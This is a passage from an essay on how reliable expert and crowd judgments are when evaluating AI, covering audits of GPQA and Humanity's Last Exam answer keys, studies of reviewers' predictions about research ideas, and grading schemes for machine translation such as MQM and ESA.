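With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, which is what random guessing would produce. The best of 19 random guessers would also be expected to score about 60%. The ranking is therefore almost no evidence of which model has better judgement. A small change to the instructions could also change the order. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead of a prediction of a particular researcher's score, Opus 5 rose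 from 51% to 62%. There is slightly better evidence for Fable 5, which rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed more reasoning.

Noise in the labels makes good judges look worse, but it doesn't make them look like guessers. If a label is right with probability L and a model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the model's expected score is

score = m × L + (1 − m) × (1 − L)

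At 77% agreement, L would be about 0.87, by the same reasoning as for HealthBench's physicians. A perfect model would then score about 87%, and a model that is right 70% of the time would score about 65%. Only a model that is right half the time would be expected to score 50%. If the labels are that accurate, a score near 50% on a much larger benchmark would therefore be good evidence that a model can't tell which proposals are better.

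This benchmark is too small to support that conclusion. A model that scored 50% could have a true score of 60%, which by the same formula means it is right about 64% of the time. That is close to the 62% implied by the researchers' agreement when they worked alone, though the 62% covers all the comparisons and the benchmark includes only the ones that seemed clearest.

The researchers' 77% comes from scores they had revised after talking to a colleague, which the models couldn't do, so the gap between 60% and 77% doesn't show that models are worse than individual experts. Before discussion, the researchers barely agreed with one another. A fairer comparison would test researchers working alone on the same 92 pairs.

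A score far enough below 50% would be informative, because a model can't be reliably wrong without detecting something that the labels also depend on. This could be how well a proposal answers its prompt. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to disregard this, but many of the models didn't. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt, Fable 5 matched the label 31% of the time when it could see the prompt and 47% when it couldn't. Across five leading models, hiding the prompt raised scores on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. A model or a person who knows the subject very well could still make this error in following the grading instructions.

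## Audits of answer keys written by experts

Unlike the safety proposals, each question in an exam-style benchmark is supposed to have one right answer, which the makers store in an answer key. Experts write the keys for the hardest exams, so each entry is an expert's judgment, reused every time a model takes the test. Other experts can check those judgments, and several groups have done so.

### How GPQA's makers tested its key

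GPQA, a 2023 benchmark, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, by one of GPQA's makers, describes how the questions were checked. An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it, then saw the writer's answer and commented. After one round of revision, a third expert did the same. Three skilled non-experts also attempted each question.

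*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts matched the key 65% of the time and non-experts 34%, even though the non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so if everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. Subject knowledge therefore made a large difference to finding the answer. Judging an answer that a model has already written and explained is a different task, and sandwiching experiments test whether non-experts can do it with a model's help.

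When an expert disagreed with the key, either could be wrong. In 25% of the disagreements, the expert described having made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%, which leaves up to 26% of the questions in doubt. If writers and checkers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong options, agreement of 65% would mean that each was right about 80% of the time. The writers chose their own topics and had longer to think, so the key is probably more accurate than that.

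These percentages measure agreement between experts, or the checkers' accuracy if one trusts the key. They don't measure calibration, because they don't take the experts' confidence into account.

A question can still be flawed even if an expert admits to making a mistake on it. The first expert to check a question on quantum computing blamed a careless error and added, "I liked the question a lot." The second noticed that the question attributed Kraus operators, which describe processes such as noise, to a quantum state. NYU's post also identifies an error in one of the coefficients. A physicist later said the intended answer was still recognisable, so the first expert may have been right to concede, but had overlooked the faulty wording.

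Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if two experts matched the answer key, or if one matched it and the other had made a clear mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. labindex, a catalogue of benchmarks, lists the experts' accuracy on this subset as 81.3%. If that figure counts both experts' original answers, one of the two experts was wrong on about 37% of the Diamond questions.

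Experts can share a misconception, or choose the right option for the wrong reason. If their mistakes were unrelated, two answers that matched the writer's would be very strong evidence that the key was correct, because both experts would seldom pick the writer's wrong option. GPQA's maker estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions were sound and guessed that false matches were rare. labindex cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 8% may be invalid.

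The best models now score too high for their scores to clearly reflect scientific ability. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%. If 8% of the questions are invalid, Gemini must match the key on at least two-fifths of the invalid ones. It could do this by working out what the question's writer meant, as the physicist did, or by having seen the key in training. The 8% figure may also be too high.

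### Review of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised it to be harder than existing benchmarks, and accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors made about 70,000 attempts to write such questions, of which about 13,000 succeeded.

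Experts then reviewed the surviving questions in two rounds. In the first, they rated each question's complexity and its fit to the subject. They had instructions to look for an "objectively correct, univocal answer", but didn't have to verify the writer's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. In the second, they selected the best questions. Before release, the organisers ran two main rounds of audits, each on a sample of 200 questions. After release, they invited the public to report errors through a bug bounty.

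In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes it at length. The company had tested its agents on these questions and found some of the answers puzzling, so it used the agents and human experts to check the answers and rationales against published research. It found evidence in peer-reviewed papers that directly conflicted with the answers to 29% of the text-only questions, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.7 percentage points. That interval presumably covers sampling error but not mistakes by the auditors.

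Some of the published examples are clearer errors than others. One question asked how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is punctured in a sterile environment, and the keyed answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant pharmacy standard as applying that limit only to vials, and an independent expert agreed that an ampule must be used immediately. Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer was oganesson. That question is itself doubtful, because chemists have made only five atoms of oganesson and predict that it is a solid, and some doubt that it is noble.

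On a third question, the auditors couldn't find good sources for the answer key's claim that adult snakeflies have fed on nectar, although the question writer's rationale said several papers had recorded it. Failing to find sources is weaker evidence against an answer than finding a standard that contradicts it, but it suggests that the question has no single accepted answer.

AI agents also can't audit an answer key independently if they rely on the same source as the question's writer, because they will confirm any mistake the writer took from it. FutureHouse found that a set of pharmacy slides can mislead research agents into giving the one-hour answer on ampules, and suspects that the same slides may have misled the question's writer.

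### The organisers' reply

By September 2025, the organisers had responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%, compared with 15.4% for HLE as a whole. With samples of 200 questions, as in the earlier audits, a rate like this has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Phan and colleagues add that the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

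The two audits nearly agree at 25%, because the lower end of FutureHouse's interval is 25.3%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many reviewers must dissent before an answer counts as doubtful. If one is enough, some sound keys will be flagged, because a lone dissenter may be mistaken. But a rule that requires several dissenters will miss a wrong key when only one reviewer knows the relevant paper.

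The organisers also argue that this much disagreement is normal for difficult expert material, and note that physicians often disagree on health questions. That is true, but it doesn't make the answer key reliable. A developer can treat a split among physicians as information about a hard case, while an exam marks every answer but one as wrong. If 18% to 29% of the key's answers are wrong, a grader who never makes a mistake will appear only 71% to 82% accurate.

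Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they can revise over time.

### Correcting the whole exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went further and rechecked all 2,500 questions. The Alibaba team used two outside suppliers to recruit experts, most of whom had master's degrees or PhDs in the relevant sciences. These experts judged each question, answer and rationale. Several models also attempted each question up to eight times, which helped identify questions where the models strongly disagreed with the key. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections and in-house experts made the final choice.

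| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% includes questions where only the rationale needed work, so it is not the share of wrong keys. The models' scores give a rough estimate of how many questions had a change that could affect a score. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 percentage points. Its score on the full text-only set rose by 10 points. If scores on unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the set. The other models' scores give estimates between 24% and 29%.

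Even this figure includes questions with sound answers but formatting problems, but it leaves out any wrong keys among the uncertain questions. Most of the physics, engineering and humanities answers that failed the first check were classed as uncertain because the reviewers couldn't establish whether they were right.

The higher scores, which Zhai and colleagues treat as evidence that their corrections work, are weaker evidence than they seem because models also helped to find the suspect questions and sometimes proposed repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if they favoured the models' answers, scores would rise whether or not those answers were right. A better test would be to have new experts solve the revised questions without seeing either answer key or the models' answers.

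Some corrections are hard to dispute. The original key placed the cause of a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements in the reticular formation, and the revised key places it in the midbrain, where that nerve originates. Other corrections depend on how one reads the question. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it, and asked how often the second accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips produce small numerical differences between drafting and checking. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has run the check could reasonably defend the original.

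Wrong keys are also common in mathematics, where experts can usually prove which answer is right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 135 problems in its benchmark of very difficult mathematics and removed 12. The benchmark originally had 350 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, so 42% needed correction or removal. That figure includes problems with faulty wording as well as those with wrong answers.

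### What the reviewers were up against

Five minutes is too short to check many of HLE's answers. For the ampule question, a reviewer has to find the right chapter of the pharmacy standard and notice that the one-hour limit applies only to vials. GPQA allowed about 15 minutes for each expert check and paid almost $100 an hour. At those rates, two checks of each of HLE's 13,000 surviving questions would have cost about $650,000, compared with about $120,000 for all of GPQA.

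Reviewers also rarely share the writer's exact specialty. GPQA's creator notes that experts in the same subfield can know different things, and a biologist who reviews a question about what snakeflies eat may never have studied snakeflies. For each uncertain question, Zhai and colleagues noted the kind of specialist it needs. Pay won't always attract the right specialists, because many of the best-qualified people already have good jobs and don't want extra work.

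A written rationale can also bias the person checking it. A reviewer who reads the writer's explanation first will tend to ask whether each step is plausible, and can easily accept a false premise that the writer also accepted. Solving the problem first may lead the reviewer to a different answer and prompt them to look for the reason. GPQA guarded against this bias by having experts answer first. HLE's reviewers checked the rationale itself, and only as far as time allowed.

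### How selecting hard questions selects wrong keys

HLE's organisers kept questions that models got wrong, which made the reviewers' job harder than random selection would have. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, so this filter would favour wrong keys even if every contributor were honest and careful. FutureHouse blames the incentive to write questions that models get wrong for the many "gotcha" questions it found.

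Take 1,000 candidate questions, of which 5% have wrong keys. Suppose models miss all 50 of those, because a correct answer doesn't match the key, and also miss 20% of the 950 correctly keyed questions, which is 190. The benchmark keeps 240 questions, and 50 of them, or about 21%, have wrong keys. In general, if e is the share of candidates with wrong keys and m is the share of correctly keyed questions that models miss,

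share of kept questions with wrong keys = e / (e + (1 − e) × m)

The problem gets worse as models improve, because they miss fewer of the correctly keyed questions. The table keeps the initial error rate at 5%.

| Correctly keyed questions that models miss | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 20% | 240 | 21% |
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 5% | about 98 | 51% |

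HLE kept about 19% of attempts at this stage. If 5% of attempts had wrong keys and all of those survived, about 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to human reviewers had wrong keys. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the initial error rate and contributors may have submitted several versions of one question. The filter also removes a question with a wrong key if a model gives the keyed answer, which may happen by chance or because the model makes the same mistake as the writer.

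Still, to get the 240 questions in the example back to a 5% error rate, reviewers would have to remove 40 of the 50 wrong keys without discarding any sound ones. A quick plausibility check won't do that. GPQA Diamond also selected for difficulty, by requiring most non-experts to fail, but it required support from the experts who had answered each question as well.

### Directing experts to suspect keys

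*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used patterns in models' responses to flag questions on nine benchmarks for expert review, and experts found problems in up to 84% of the flagged questions. This method saves experts a lot of time, but the result doesn't show how many flawed questions it missed.

An answer key may be wrong if weak models answer the question almost at random while strong models converge on an option other than the keyed one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found this pattern in six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. Those six keys could be wrong, but GPQA's writers also designed the wrong options to be tempting, and strong models may have fallen for them. The paper treats the keys as correct because non-experts can't reliably determine which explanation is right. The statistics can therefore help an expert choose which questions to check, but someone still has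 to solve those questions to find out whether the keys are wrong.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) included some of this checking in its question-writing process. Contributors had to write out a full solution, which in several cases exposed a mistake in their own answer. They then saw how five models had replied, and often revised the question or answer as a result. A question could enter the benchmark if as many as three of the five models solved it, so the selection effect should be weaker than in HLE. Contributors also reviewed their questions again if no model had solved them. Such questions are a sensible place to look for wrong keys, but contributors who reread their own solutions may repeat the original mistake.

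## Researchers' verdicts checked against results

Checking a research idea takes months because somebody has to run the experiments, whereas an auditor can check an exam answer as soon as they find the right source. Baig and colleagues had researchers grade AI safety proposals, but nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the study could measure only agreement. In a few other studies, researchers' verdicts on ideas or findings can be compared with later results.

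A careful reader can be good at judging whether a text is sound but bad at predicting whether an idea will work. The two skills are easy to confuse, but judging soundness means looking for faults in the text, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data, while predicting success means estimating an outcome the text doesn't contain.

### Grading ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) wrote 49 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. A model rewrote every idea in the same style to hide who had written it. Then 79 NLP researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, two to four per idea, with scores from 1 to 10.

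The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Their overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68.

Agreement among the idea reviewers was low. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half put those ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers for two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2021 and ICLR 2024, agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time. Conference reviewers read finished papers with results, which probably makes agreement easier. The idea reviewers were as confident as the ICLR reviewers, though, with both groups averaging 3.7 out of 5.

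For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then paid 43 researchers to run the experiments for one of the ideas each, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher chose a topic they knew and was randomly assigned an idea within it. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers wrote 181 blind reviews of the results, four or five per project.

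| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and finished behind, although the final differences could be due to chance when each idea is treated as one data point. On most measures, an idea's first score was only weakly correlated with its later one, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

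### What the drop implies about the first verdicts

The first reviewers seem to have overrated the AI ideas, and their comments support this. Many assumed that the experiments would succeed. One admitted that the result was "pretty hard to predict" but thought the paper would be solid if the experiments worked. Once there were results, nearly all the reviewers considered them, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that reviewers had hardly mentioned before.

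But some of the drop may be due to luck. In the first study, the average AI idea scored about 0.4 points higher than the average human idea on expected effectiveness, but the gap was 1.2 points among the ideas that researchers went on to carry out. If the extra 0.8 came from reviewers who happened to be generous or harsh, it would disappear with new reviewers, however the experiments turned out. That would account for less than half of the 1.83-point difference between the two drops in effectiveness.

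The weak correlations also need care. When two sets of scores are noisy, the highest correlation one can expect between them is

maximum correlation = √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets. If the first scores had a reliability of 0.3 and the second 0.6, the correlation would be at most about 0.42, even if the better idea always led to the better project. So the first scores were a poor guide to the later ones, but this could be because the reviewers were inconsistent rather than because the quality of an idea is unrelated to how it turns out.

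Only one person carried out each idea, so a disappointing project could reflect a weak idea or poor execution of a good one. This matters less for comparing the two groups, because ideas were assigned at random and reviewers thought both groups had followed them about equally faithfully (6.42 out of 10 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones). But the researchers with human ideas spent longer on them, 113 hours compared with 94.

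They also had to make about three changes to each project's experiments. In six of the AI projects, they replaced a proposed human study with automatic scoring. One idea about cultural role-play had excited a reviewer because native speakers would judge the answers. In the version they ran, a language model judged them instead, which a later reviewer counted as a weakness. Leaving out all six projects didn't change the main result.

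The second scores are also expert opinions, though better informed, so comparing them with the first gives only a rough measure of accuracy. The follow-up also covers only prompting methods, and its AI-generated ideas came from a model that is now old.

### Choosing which idea will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a firmer reference standard. They took pairs of methods that a published paper had tested against each other, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. This measures accuracy directly, except where the published results are wrong.

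Wen and colleagues recruited 25 NLP experts, five for each of five topics, and showed them 45 pairs of research ideas. For each pair, the experts spent about nine minutes predicting which idea would do better in experiments. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained for the task and given a tool for finding earlier papers was right on 29 (64.4%).

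With only 45 pairs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to 36 percentage points, so the trained model's lead over the experts could be due to chance. The experts also judged what Wen and colleagues call a challenging subset. They might have done better on the full set of 1,585 pairs, as the model did, scoring 77%. But the scoring was stricter for the model, which had to give the same answer with the two ideas in either order.

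Wen and colleagues also report a "ceiling" of 60.0% for people, which they calculated by keeping only the most accurate expert on each topic. This isn't evidence of skill, because they chose and scored those experts on the same pairs. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best of them would score about 69% on average.

The agreement figure is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. Experts matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time. On average, two experts must have agreed on roughly 55% to 63% of pairs, which is above chance, but their majority vote was no more accurate than guessing.

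*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) has a clearer case of agreement without accuracy. Fifteen practitioners predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors and records which does better. The practitioners agreed well with one another (kappa 0.53), but they were right only 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests. With a correlation of 0.54 between practitioners, the number of independent opinions in the panel is

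15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) = 1.8

The practitioners seem to have shared mistaken beliefs about what visitors like. Mathematical complexity may have similarly misled the experts in Wen and colleagues' study, who often favored complicated ideas that turned out to be ineffective.

Unlike the experts, the trained model had feedback on a large number of cases. GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 older pairs with the winners marked, and 77% afterward. Researchers learn how their own projects turn out, but that may be a few dozen results over a career, many of them long after the prediction. This difference fits Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on quick feedback, but it doesn't show that the same training would work on people.

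Researchers show some skill at certain forecasts about their field. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people with comparable expertise answered questions about 100 advances in AI, using the same packets of evidence as GPT-4o. They got 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. Many of the advances had already happened, and although participants were told to skip any they recognised, partly remembered news could still have helped them.

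### Whether confidence helps

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) directly measured whether experts' confidence tracks their accuracy, which few studies have done. They took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with the main result changed, for example from an increase to a decrease. The 171 neuroscientists who passed the study's checks tried to pick the real abstract from each pair, then used sliders to rate their confidence and their expertise on the topic.

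The researchers were right 63.4% of the time. When Luo and colleagues kept only the answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise, accuracy rose to 66.2%. With only about 200 answers in that group, the gain is within the margin of error. A rating of around 50 out of 100 was enough to be in the top fifth, so the comparison also doesn't test true specialists. Language models averaged 81.4% by choosing the version whose text they could predict better.

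The neuroscientists were more accurate when they were more confident, so Luo and colleagues call them calibrated. But the study can't show calibration in the strict sense, because the ends of the confidence slider were marked only "lower" and "higher" rather than with percentages.

It wasn't a great deal. The preprint, also titled *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), gives a regression of accuracy on confidence:

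chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.02 + 0.01 × confidence))

If confidence is the raw slider value, an answer at the bottom of the scale is right about 51% of the time, one in the middle 63%, and one at the top about 73%. Because of rounding, the last figure could be anywhere from 63% to 82%. A developer who kept only the most confident answers would still get many wrong ones.

A later paper, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, also relates confidence to accuracy on this task, but it uses the same 171 people, so it isn't an independent replication. The closest thing to a replication comes from other sciences. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and each answered questions in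 their own subfield. The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

Overall accuracy was only about 20%, but it ranged from about 5% on questions the experts rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, a far stronger relationship than in the neuroscience study. The top rating must have been fairly rare, though. If accuracy was at least 5% at every rating, an overall average of 20% means that at most a fifth of the answers were in the top group.

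The format of the questions may explain some of the relationship. Two-fifths were multiple choice, and others asked for a number, which is much harder to guess correctly. Experts who rated the multiple-choice questions as more predictable would look well calibrated even without insight into the science. Still, the experts' ratings also tracked which questions language models got right, while the models' own ratings hardly did. A developer could therefore use experts to decide which predictions are worth making, even if the experts' own predictions are mostly wrong.

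The practitioners' confidence didn't predict their accuracy on the A/B tests. They were right on 49.3% of the answers they felt most sure about. Confidence may be more informative in natural science because some results follow from well-established principles, and an expert can tell when one applies. The practitioners may have felt surest when a page fitted their shared beliefs, but those beliefs didn't predict what visitors would do.

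### Judging finished research

When a study is already written up, a grader can inspect its methods and results as well as its idea. That should make prediction easier, but it is unclear by how much. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) asked groups of beginners and groups of more experienced researchers whether published claims would hold up if someone repeated the study. Everyone gave a first estimate, discussed it with their group and then revised it. None of the groups specialised in all the topics, so the study compares levels of experience in assessing research rather than knowledge of the subject.

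For the 29 claims with a large enough repeat study, the beginners' final estimates predicted the result correctly 69% of the time and the experienced groups' 61%, a difference of about two claims. The repeat studies found a significant effect in the original direction for 19 of the 29 claims, so neither group clearly beat the 66% that someone would have scored by predicting such an effect every time.

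Marcoci and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which laypeople and first-year students predicted 59% of replications correctly from a plain description of the study, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. So knowing how strong the evidence is seems to improve predictions, and people without a research background can use that information if somebody explains it.

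Grading a weak paper may require no prediction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper of their own. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if for a conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6, with a confidence of 4 out of 5, and the other 1 out of 6, with a confidence of 5.

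The graders had spent months on the same question, so few people can have known the subject better. One agent tried several ways to detect, from a model's internal workings, that its data had changed. When they failed, the agent concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, whose own paper was about building such a detector, called this a "huge leap". A careful outsider could have made that objection, and an AI reviewer made a similar one. But Nguyen also saw how much of the work earlier papers had already covered, which takes knowledge of the field. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the researchers, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones.

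The verdicts are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how reliable the graders were. It reports no independent second set of expert grades, and two confident rejections can't show whether the graders' confidence was well calibrated. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that, because both papers were poor, they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or just reject everything. The same problem applies to the human graders. Mixing in a good paper on the same question by other researchers, without saying which was which, would test both groups.

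Before the results were in, twelve collaborators on the study predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't, and the agents did. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and the agents completed nearly all of the engineering without help. The two rejections are consistent with an estimate of 30%, but also with 10% or 50%, and it would take many more papers to find out which was best calibrated.

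## Professional translators and crowd workers

In most of the studies so far, experts graded alone or alongside a model, and any non-experts often graded different material or used a different method. Machine translation offers a cleaner comparison because researchers have had professional translators and crowd workers grade the same outputs, and have had professionals grade them using more than one method.

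*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used translations from the 2020 competition run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The translations covered 1,418 segments (passages of one or more sentences) for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English, each in ten versions. People wrote three of the German versions and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest. For one of the human German versions, called Human-P, the writers paraphrased an existing translation, changing its wording as much as possible.

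Crowd workers gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6. Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale, with three of them scoring each segment. Another six professionals per pair marked individual errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), again with three to a segment. The study measured agreement between these groups but didn't record how confident graders were, so it provides no evidence about calibration.

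### Scoring a sentence under MQM

An MQM grader highlights each error, assigns it a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and rates its severity. A major error, which could mislead the reader, adds 5 penalty points. A minor error adds 1, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A segment too garbled to identify separate errors gets 25. Graders mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the worst possible score.

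A grading guide in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) includes a real sentence about three wires in a circuit, which carry "an actual input, its inverted counterpart and sign of the input". The Russian translation got all three wrong. The guide doesn't rate how severe each mistake is, so the ratings below are illustrative.

| English source | Meaning of the Russian | Category | Severity | Points |
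|---|---|---|---|---|
| actual input | main input | Accuracy (mistranslation) | Minor | 1 |
| inverted counterpart | inverted copy | Accuracy (mistranslation) | Minor | 1 |
| sign of the input | input signal | Accuracy (mistranslation) | Major | 5 |
| Total | | | | 7 |

Another grader might consider "main input" a major error because it suggests that the other wires matter less. That grader's total would be 11, even though both graders found the same three mistakes. The segment's final score is the average of its graders' totals.

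### Changing the grader and changing the method

The table shows where the human translations ranked in each condition, and how many pairs of versions were ranked in the same order as under MQM. It also includes the original WMT grades, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers and translators graded English to German, while crowd workers graded Chinese to English by comparing each output with a human translation instead of the Chinese source.

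| | WMT's graders | Crowd workers, single score | Professionals, single score | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of human translations, German | 1, 4, 10 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ranks of human translations, English | 9 (only one graded) | 2, 7 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Pairs ordered as under MQM, German | 29 of 45 | 41 of 45 | 44 of 45 | – |
| Pairs ordered as under MQM, English | 18 of 36 | 27 of 45 | 44 of 45, one tie | – |

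Replacing professionals with crowd workers on the same 0-to-6 scale changed the English ranking a great deal. The crowd's ranking matched MQM on 27 pairs, while a random order would match on 22 or 23. The crowd's German ranking was much closer to MQM's. When professionals did the grading, switching from a single score to MQM hardly changed either ranking.

The method mattered more for individual segments. The professionals' single scores and MQM scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 at that level, so the two methods ordered roughly three-quarters of pairs the same way. Averaging over more than a thousand segments hides these differences when the aim is to rank systems, but it doesn't help a developer who uses verdicts one at a time, for example to decide which answers need correcting.

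The crowd workers erred mainly by overrating machine translations. They gave the best human translation into German an average of 5.31, close to the professionals' 5.16. But they gave the best machine translation 5.11, compared with the professionals' 3.95.

The crowd workers may have lacked the skill to spot errors, or they may not have read carefully. Careless grading could hide differences between systems, because someone who scores at random gives them all about the same average. All the graders were native speakers of the language they were grading, but that doesn't show how well the crowd workers could read the source text.

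Freitag and colleagues suggest that Human-P did badly because crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. But it did worst of all with WMT's German graders, who were researchers and translators. Some of that result may be noise, because WMT had fewer than one usable grade for every two segments and graded different documents for different systems. Still, it suggests that a pool with some professionals can rank systems poorly if the procedure is weak.

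Using MQM as the reference standard also means that professionals are judged against other professionals. Automatic metrics, which score translations by formula or with a trained model, are a partial outside check. For German, their rankings of the machine systems had an average correlation of 0.64 with MQM and 0.44 with WMT's grades. For English, the averages were 0.44 with MQM and 0.31 with WMT's grades. Metrics have their own biases, but they don't use any of these graders' verdicts, so their higher correlations with MQM are some evidence that the MQM rankings are more accurate.

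The professionals who used MQM had training in the scheme and had assessed translations before. The study therefore compares people who had both subject expertise and evaluation practice with people who probably had neither, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### How many grades a stable ranking needs

Freitag and colleagues estimated how many MQM grades a project needs to put about 43 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as their full data did. They arrived at 951 segments per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. At the pace of their study, that would take one or two professionals for English to German and nearly four for Chinese to English.

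They made no such estimate for single scores from either group. The crowd workers gave 2,000 grades per system for Chinese to English, but their ranking of the systems was still far from the professionals'. If a shared bias caused the difference, more grades would not have fixed it.

Using only a few professionals is risky unless the project assigns the work carefully. In Chinese-to-English translation, the harshest MQM grader deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient deducted 3.50, while the best and worst machine systems differed by only 0.82. If different people had graded different systems, differences in their severity could easily have determined the ranking. In this study, each grader scored all ten versions of a document, so a harsh grader lowered every system's score. A project can assign work this way with any kind of grader.

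MQM did seem to help professionals agree with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites the Google study's pairwise agreement of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and describes both as significantly better than agreement with single-score methods.

### Simpler schemes and more careful graders

MQM is slow and requires graders who know its categories. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a simpler scheme, ESA, in which graders highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, but don't categorise them. They then give the segment a score from 0 to 100. ESA was 32% faster than MQM, and graders agreed more with each other and with their own earlier verdicts. Scores calculated from the highlighted errors alone worked less well, so graders' overall scores seem to add information beyond the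 errors they mark.

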